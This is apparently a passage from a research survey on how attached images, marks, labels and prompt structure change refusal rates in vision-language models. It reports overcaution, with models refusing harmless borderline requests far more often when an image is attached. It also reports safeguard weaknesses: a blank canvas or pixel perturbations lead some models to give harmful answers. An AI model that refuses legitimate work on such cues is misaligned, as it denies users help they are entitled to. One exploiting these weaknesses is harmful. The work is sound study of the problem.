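Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC caused practically no loss on MME, while Wei and colleagues found a loss of about a tenth with the same method and model. Their starting scores also differ, so the test set-ups cannot have been identical.

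Zou and colleagues measured false alarms by asking each model to classify harmless inputs as safe or unsafe, not by counting refusals. The largest increase in wrong classifications was 1.6 points, in ShareGPT4V. Wei and colleagues used ordinary questions, on which a refusal would usually lower the score. Neither group tested harmless requests that look dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

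The results in MARS depend heavily on the choice of test. After the correction, Qwen3.5 refused hardly any more safe images, but its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell by a quarter. The researchers describe this as modest over-refusal, which understates the loss. The other four models' MMMU scores hardly changed.

The threshold in JRS-Rem mostly determines how much the method reduces performance on harmless tasks. Lowering it from 0.2 to zero in LLaVA-1.5-7B cut harmful answers on HADES only from 12.4% to 11.4%, but reduced the ScienceQA score from 64.0 to 59.3. Corrections that apply only above a threshold reduce performance less because most harmless images never trigger them.

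A typed instruction to check the image for harm needs no access to hidden states, but it can reduce performance on harmless tasks far more than methods that use them. Zou and colleagues found that such an instruction moves both harmless and harmful inputs towards the unsafe side. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score from 64.0 to 39.5.

Newer models have less to gain from correction when the typed words are harmful. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the HADES requests without correction and 0.9% with JRS-Rem. The benefit is larger when the typed message is neutral. In the experiments with MARS, the same model initially refused 94.7% of HADES inputs with the original harmful wording and 62.0% with a neutral message. MARS raised the refusal rate with the neutral message to 98.3% and left the model's MMMU score unchanged.

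## Small changes to the input that change the decision but not the request

People can type a request on its own, attach a picture to it or send it as a picture of text, and software can arrange the parts of the prompt in different ways. Ideally, these differences wouldn't change whether a model refuses the request. But in several models, attaching a blank image to a harmless question can cause a refusal. Nearly all the evidence for such effects comes from models' replies, not their hidden states, so it helps to have a simple account of what a changed refusal rate implies.

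### Distance from the threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score $s$ and refuses if the score is above a threshold $\theta$. A change to the input, such as an added image, shifts the score by $\delta$. The model then refuses if

$$s + \delta > \theta.$$

A change to the input flips the decision only if it moves the request's score past the threshold $\theta$, so the shift $\delta$ has to be larger than the score's distance from $\theta$. The examples below use invented requests, a threshold of 5, and a shift of 1.5 in either direction.

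| Request | Score | Shift of +1.5 | Shift of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: how to bake bread | 1 | 2.5, answered | −0.5, answered |
| Borderline but harmless: which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | 4 | 5.5, refused | 2.5, answered |
| Mildly harmful: how to secretly read a partner's messages | 6 | 7.5, refused | 4.5, answered |
| Clearly harmful: how to poison a neighbour | 9 | 10.5, refused | 7.5, refused |

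The upward shift changes the decision only on the borderline request, and the downward shift only on the mildly harmful one. A test that used just the first and last requests would find no effect. This may be why a white square made so little difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues, who mostly chose requests of those two kinds.

The model also applies to whole sets of requests. If the scores in a set follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

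$$\text{share refused} = \Phi\left(\frac{m + \delta - \theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A shift of one standard deviation raises a refusal rate of 50% to 84%, but it raises a rate of 2% only to 15%, and a rate of 98% to 99.9%. The same shift can therefore look large or small in percentage points, depending on where the rate started.

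The score here is hypothetical. Replies alone cannot show whether an image raised the score or lowered the threshold, because both affect the decision in the same way.

### The same text with and without a blank canvas

The most thorough test of this kind is *The Uncontrolled Variable*. The researchers sent models the same typed requests with and without a blank canvas, a plain white image. Every request in a condition came with an identical file, so the image carried no information about any particular request. The neutral requests were 100 everyday instructions. The borderline ones were 100 harmless questions that sound harmful, taken from the OR-Bench collection. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-5 mini judged to be refusals.

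| Model | Neutral: no image → canvas | Borderline but harmless: no image → canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 |

Because each request appears in both conditions, the researchers could compare the two replies directly. They used the exact McNemar test, which ignores requests with the same outcome both times and counts only those that changed. If the canvas had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ requests that changed from answered to refused and $c$ that changed from refused to answered, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

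$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

capped at 1. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, ten borderline requests changed to refusals and one changed the other way. The formula gives $2 \times (1 + 11)/2048 \approx 0.012$. This would normally count as significant, but the researchers ran many tests, and the result did not survive their correction for that. The increases on borderline requests in Claude, GPT-4o mini, Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL-8B easily did.

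The first 100 borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken them from the top of a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test on three models with 300 requests from ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points in Claude, 36 in GPT-4o mini and 35 in Flash-Lite. Every model refused more often on every topic, but the topic with the largest rise varied by model. In Claude it was deception, where refusals went from 7% to 87%.

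The researchers call this a threshold shift, because borderline requests changed much more than neutral ones. The pattern roughly fits the simple model, but the numbers do not fit well if every request shifts by the same amount. Claude's rise from 12% to 63% corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. If neutral requests had the same spread of scores, that shift would raise their refusal rate from 2% to about 29%, yet it stayed at 2%. For Flash-Lite, the same calculation gives a rise from 1% to about 7%, but the actual rate was 14%.

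Most neutral requests may be further from Claude's threshold than a 2% refusal rate suggests, and the two refusals may have been exceptions. Alternatively, the canvas may add more to a sensitive request's score than to a neutral one's. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it measured only replies. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for a follow-up because its weights are public, so researchers could measure its harm and refusal signals with and without the canvas.

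The choice of judge probably does not explain the effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same replies to the 300 requests, the increases were 57, 34 and 35 points. A judge could still mistake a change of style for a refusal more often when an image is attached. To check, the researchers compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels on 100 replies from a related experiment. GPT-5 mini overcounted refusals by 4.1 points without an image and 7.8 points with one. The difference of 3.8 points is small compared with Claude's increase, but its confidence interval runs from −8.3 to 15.9, so the smallest of the significant effects are less certain.

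### Colour, size and the mere claim of an attachment

If only the presence of an image mattered, any irrelevant image would have the same effect. The researchers tested this with a line drawing of a rabbit. They also tried a system message, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling the model that the image carried no information and should be ignored. The table shows the percentage of borderline harmless requests that were refused.

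| Attached image | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| White canvas | 64 | 43 | 34 | 14 |
| White canvas, told to ignore it | 52 | 36 | 28 | 47 |
| Rabbit drawing | 58 | 44 | 63 | 25 |

The drawing raised refusals in the same three models as the canvas did. In those models, the instruction to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. Flash behaved differently. The canvas alone had no effect on it, but the canvas with the instruction raised its refusals by 32 points. (Its 10-point rise with the drawing shrank slightly in a second run and was no longer significant.)

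Other details of the image also affected refusals in some models. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and all 22 decisions that changed were refusals with the black canvas. Flash-Lite also refused 30 points more often with an image of a caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same size. The difference was 28 points in Claude and one point in GPT-4o mini.

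These comparisons used single files, so the researchers made three drawings and three captions to check whether the content effect depended on a particular one. Compared with blank images of the same size, the drawings and captions raised refusals by 23 to 25 points on average in Claude and Flash-Lite. In GPT-4o mini, the captions made almost no difference and the drawings lowered refusals by 8 points, though refusals remained far above the rate with no image.

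For Qwen3-VL-8B, size mattered more than colour. The table shows the increase in refusals over the same requests without an image, in percentage points.

| Canvas colour | 256 × 256 pixels | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 | 1536 × 1536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23 | 26 | 31 | 36 |
| Grey | 20 | 33 | 36 | 39 |
| Black | 23 | 26 | 33 | 35 |

To find out whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would react to the instruction without an image, the researchers tested the instruction in stages with nothing attached. With no system message, the model refused 14% of the borderline requests. A system message that only told it to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%. Adding that any attached file was a meaningless placeholder raised it to 40%, and replacing "file" with "image" made little difference (39%). Flash therefore became more likely to refuse when a message referred to an attachment, whether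 or not there was one. The rise from 14% to 24% also shows that even an apparently neutral system message can change refusal rates, which could affect other experiments.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, attaching an image had a larger effect on refusals than a system message about images. The message was worded to be true whether or not an image was attached. On its own, it raised refusals from 51% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. With the message kept in place, attaching a canvas raised them from 59% to 79%, and every request refused without the canvas was also refused with it.

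### Longer input and different software do not explain it

An image adds visual tokens, so a model might refuse more often just because its input is longer. To test this, the researchers padded the typed requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with repeated neutral sentences, adding about as many tokens as a canvas would. Without padding or an image, the model refused 54% of the requests.

| Added tokens | Refused with padding text | Refused with a white canvas |
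|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Padding never raised refusals above the original 54%, so input length does not explain why larger canvases led to more refusals. The number of visual tokens might still matter in some other way, since it also rose with canvas size.

Companies that host models may add filters or process images before the model receives them. Such filters are not necessary for the change in refusals, because it also occurred in Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran themselves without any filters. They ran Gemma 3 12B both on their own computers and through a commercial host. The canvas raised refusals from 5% to 12% on their own system and from 6% to 13% on the commercial one. This is good evidence that the host made little difference for Gemma, but we can't tell from it how much hosting contributes to the much larger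 effects in Claude or GPT-4o mini.

Not all vision-language models show the effect. It was absent or too small to be significant in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Within the Qwen family, refusals of the borderline requests rose from 72% to 80% in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 37% to 38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 54% to 82% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Distance from the threshold is unlikely to explain the small change in Qwen2.5-VL, since a model that refuses 37% of a set probably has many requests near its threshold. The canvas seems to have had little effect on the model's score on average. Successive Qwen models differ in their encoders, pretraining data and safety training, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

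### The harm prevented, and the opposite effect in Pixtral

A model that becomes more cautious about harmless requests might also give fewer harmful answers. The researchers tested this with harmful requests, which for the hosted models came from a matching part of OR-Bench. The next table compares the change in refusals of borderline harmless requests with the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

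| Model | Harmless refusals, change in points | Harmful answers: no image → canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51 | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | +34 | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +23 | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +29 | 2% → 1% |
| Pixtral-12B | −2 | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −8 | 37% → 76% |

The canvas did eliminate all 18 of Claude's harmful answers. Qwen3-VL-8B already gave almost no harmful answers without the canvas, yet adding it still raised refusals of harmless requests by 29 points. The threshold model would predict this for any model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests but has many harmless ones just below its threshold.

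Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If that share is $\pi$, the canvas breaks even when one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ unnecessary refusals, with

$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\text{rise in harmless refusals}}{\text{fall in harmful answers}}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests to Claude are harmful and the other 9,900 are harmless but borderline. The canvas would prevent 18 harmful answers and cause 5,049 unnecessary refusals, about 280 for each harmful answer prevented. If only one in twenty of the harmless requests were borderline and the rest were neutral, there would be about 14 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented, because Claude's refusals of neutral requests did not rise. The researchers leave the final judgement to whoever deploys the model, which seems right because the result depends so much on the mix of requests.

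Pixtral and LLaVA moved in the opposite direction. With the canvas, their harmful answers rose by 33 and 39 points, while their refusals of harmless requests barely changed or fell slightly. The threshold model explains why the effect appears mainly on harmful requests. If the canvas lowers the refusal score, a harmless request that was already answered will still be answered, but a harmful one just above the threshold will fall below it and be answered too. LLaVA's result also agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding that a blank image moved the same model's hidden states towards the safe side.

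Some of this rise may come from the canvas removing warnings and making answers fuller, rather than turning refusals into answers. In one example about phishing, the model without the canvas warned that the activity was illegal before answering, but with the canvas it went straight to a detailed guide.

For a single model, the size and perhaps the direction of the shift also depend on how the request is written. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers more often on a different set of harmful requests. When these were plainly worded, the canvas reduced harmful answers from 17% to 7%. In all ten cases where the canvas prevented a harmful answer, the model had originally begun with a refusal and then provided the harmful content anyway; with the canvas, it kept to the refusal. Across three disguised versions of the requests, the effect ranged from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 10, although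 the rise was not quite statistically significant.

### Could an attachment be a sign of risk?

One possible explanation for the extra refusals is that people attach images more often to sensitive or harmful requests than to harmless ones. A model that became more cautious whenever it received an attachment would then be using real evidence. The researchers take this possibility seriously but say they cannot test it, because they have no data on how people use these models.

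They answer that such a policy should respond in the same way to every uninformative image. The color and size of a blank canvas give no information about a typed request, yet changing them changed refusals in some models. Flash also reacted to an attachment that did not exist. The researchers conclude that the models rely on a shortcut rather than a sensible estimate of risk.

This is a good argument against a policy based only on whether an image is attached, but a weaker one against the idea that models learned a rough association with risk. If safety training included many harmful requests rendered as text in images, for instance, a captioned image might resemble those examples more than a blank one does, and greater caution would be unsurprising. The effect of canvas size is harder to explain this way. Even an association that holds in the training data could be a poor guide to what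 users send.

For the charitable reading to hold, attachments would also have to correlate strongly with harm, because Claude's refusals rose about fivefold on questions whose wording already showed they were harmless. Data on real requests could show whether attachments predict harm well enough to justify even part of that increase.

### Rendered instructions with slight visual changes

In the experiments with the blank canvas, the request was always typed. *DUAL-Bench* tests whether refusals are stable when the harmful text is inside the image. The researchers rendered 1,200 harmful instructions from 12 categories as images. They made a harmless version of each by replacing the dangerous part, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making a cake. The typed message asked the model only to describe the image. The table shows the percentage of images that each model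 refused to describe, for some of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Harmless instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

The layout and typed message were the same for both versions, so the harmful content caused most of GPT-4.1's refusals. The evidence is only behavioural, though, and the refusal rates include some other failures. GPT-4.1 sometimes followed a harmless instruction in the image instead of describing it, which the judge counted as a refusal. Similar mistakes and difficulty reading the text probably account for most of Llama 4 Scout's 12.7% refusal rate.

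The researchers prefer that a model describe the image and warn about the harmful content rather than refuse. GPT-5 Nano did this most often, but for only 12.9% of the harmful images.

They then changed each image while keeping the instruction readable, by placing the text on a photograph or visual noise, rotating it, shrinking the font or translating it. Refusal rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini varied by more than 25 percentage points across these versions. Noise raised GPT-4.1's refusals of harmful images from 70% to 82%. The researchers suggest that noisy images may resemble images from GPT-4.1's safety training, but this is a guess because the model is closed.

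In the GPT-5 and Gemini families, the average variation was below 5 points. The researchers conclude that models that refuse more often tend to have less stable refusals. Part of this pattern could come from the models' different starting rates. Under the bell-curve model, GPT-4.1's rise from 70% to 82% is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would raise GPT-5's rate only from 2.8% to about 6.4%. GPT-5 may therefore be just as sensitive to visual changes but have fewer requests close enough to its threshold for those changes to alter the decision.

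Translation sometimes had a larger effect than the visual changes. Translating the harmful instructions into Chinese reduced the share of images that Qwen2.5-VL-32B described directly from 80% to 61%, and GPT-5 Nano's share from 86% to 62%. Translation keeps the request's meaning but gives the model different characters to read, so it changes the input much more than a noisy background does.

### Coloured circles and warning labels

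A mark on an image can also affect whether a model refuses. *SAVeS* gave models instructions for a household robot that were safe in one scene and dangerous in another. It drew coloured circles on the images and asked the models to check for risks before making a plan. The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-8B on 67 pairs of scenes from MSSBench, an existing test. The judge counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or objected because of a risk.

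| Image and prompt | Dangerous scenes refused | Correct danger named | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | 34.3 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| White circles | 41.8 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Red circles; prompt says to focus on red circles | 73.1 | 28.4 | 38.8 |
| Red circles; prompt mentions circles but no colour | 46.3 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| White circles; prompt says to focus on red circles | 26.9 | 6.0 | 10.4 |

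The large effect seems to require both red circles in the image and a prompt that refers to them. With both, the rate was 73.1%. With red circles and a prompt that mentioned no colour, it was 46.3%, only three scenes more than the 41.8% for white circles. The researchers conclude from the gap between 73.1% and 41.8% that the model associates red with danger, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the circles' colour.

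The effect of circle color also depends on the pictures. On the researchers' own 60 pairs of scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 85.0% of the dangerous scenes with red circles and 80.0% with white ones. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 88.3% with red circles and 90.0% with white ones. A general association between red and danger should have produced a clearer difference in these tests.

Red circles on randomly chosen parts of the MSSBench images made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 95.5% of the dangerous scenes and 79.1% of the safe ones. The model named the correct danger in only 10.4% of the dangerous scenes, the same share as without circles. These refusals had little to do with the actual risk. On the researchers' own images, though, random red circles did not cause a similar rise in refusals.

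Words had a more consistent effect in the Qwen models. A sticker reading "DANGER" raised refusals of safe scenes from 20.0% to 73.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 23.3% to 91.7% in Qwen3-VL-32B. A "SAFE" sticker had a much smaller effect, lowering refusals of dangerous scenes from 65.0% to 58.3% in the smaller model and from 86.7% to 85.0% in the larger one. A warning label can be evidence about a scene, so some extra caution is reasonable, but a model that refuses nine in ten safe scenes is relying far more on the label than on the rest of the picture.

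Some changes to an image make refusals more accurate. Adding a close-up of the important region to the full MSSBench picture raised Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate for dangerous scenes from 31.3% to 62.1%. The model named the correct danger in 45.5% of these scenes, up from 6.0%, while refusals of safe scenes rose only from 16.4% to 18.2%. The close-up seems to have helped the model notice the danger, whereas the blank canvas contained nothing that could help. All these results measure behaviour, so a correctly named danger is only indirect evidence that the model recognises harm internally.

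### Changes to the prompt's structure, and changes people can hardly see

*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) reports that models' safety behaviour can change when the user and assistant roles are swapped or the image tokens are moved, even if the wording and image stay the same. Most users of deployed products cannot make these changes because the software builds the full prompt for them. Developers can, and might do so without thinking of them as safety decisions. The finding fits the earlier result that models refused less often without the template tokens that follow a request.

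Balakrishnan and Mendapara found that slightly altering the pixels in images of harmful text also turned some refusals into compliance, although the text became no clearer to people. They did not measure the models' internal states or report a control with random changes of the same size. The alterations also changed how well the models could read the text, so the results do not clearly show that the models read the same words but judged them differently.
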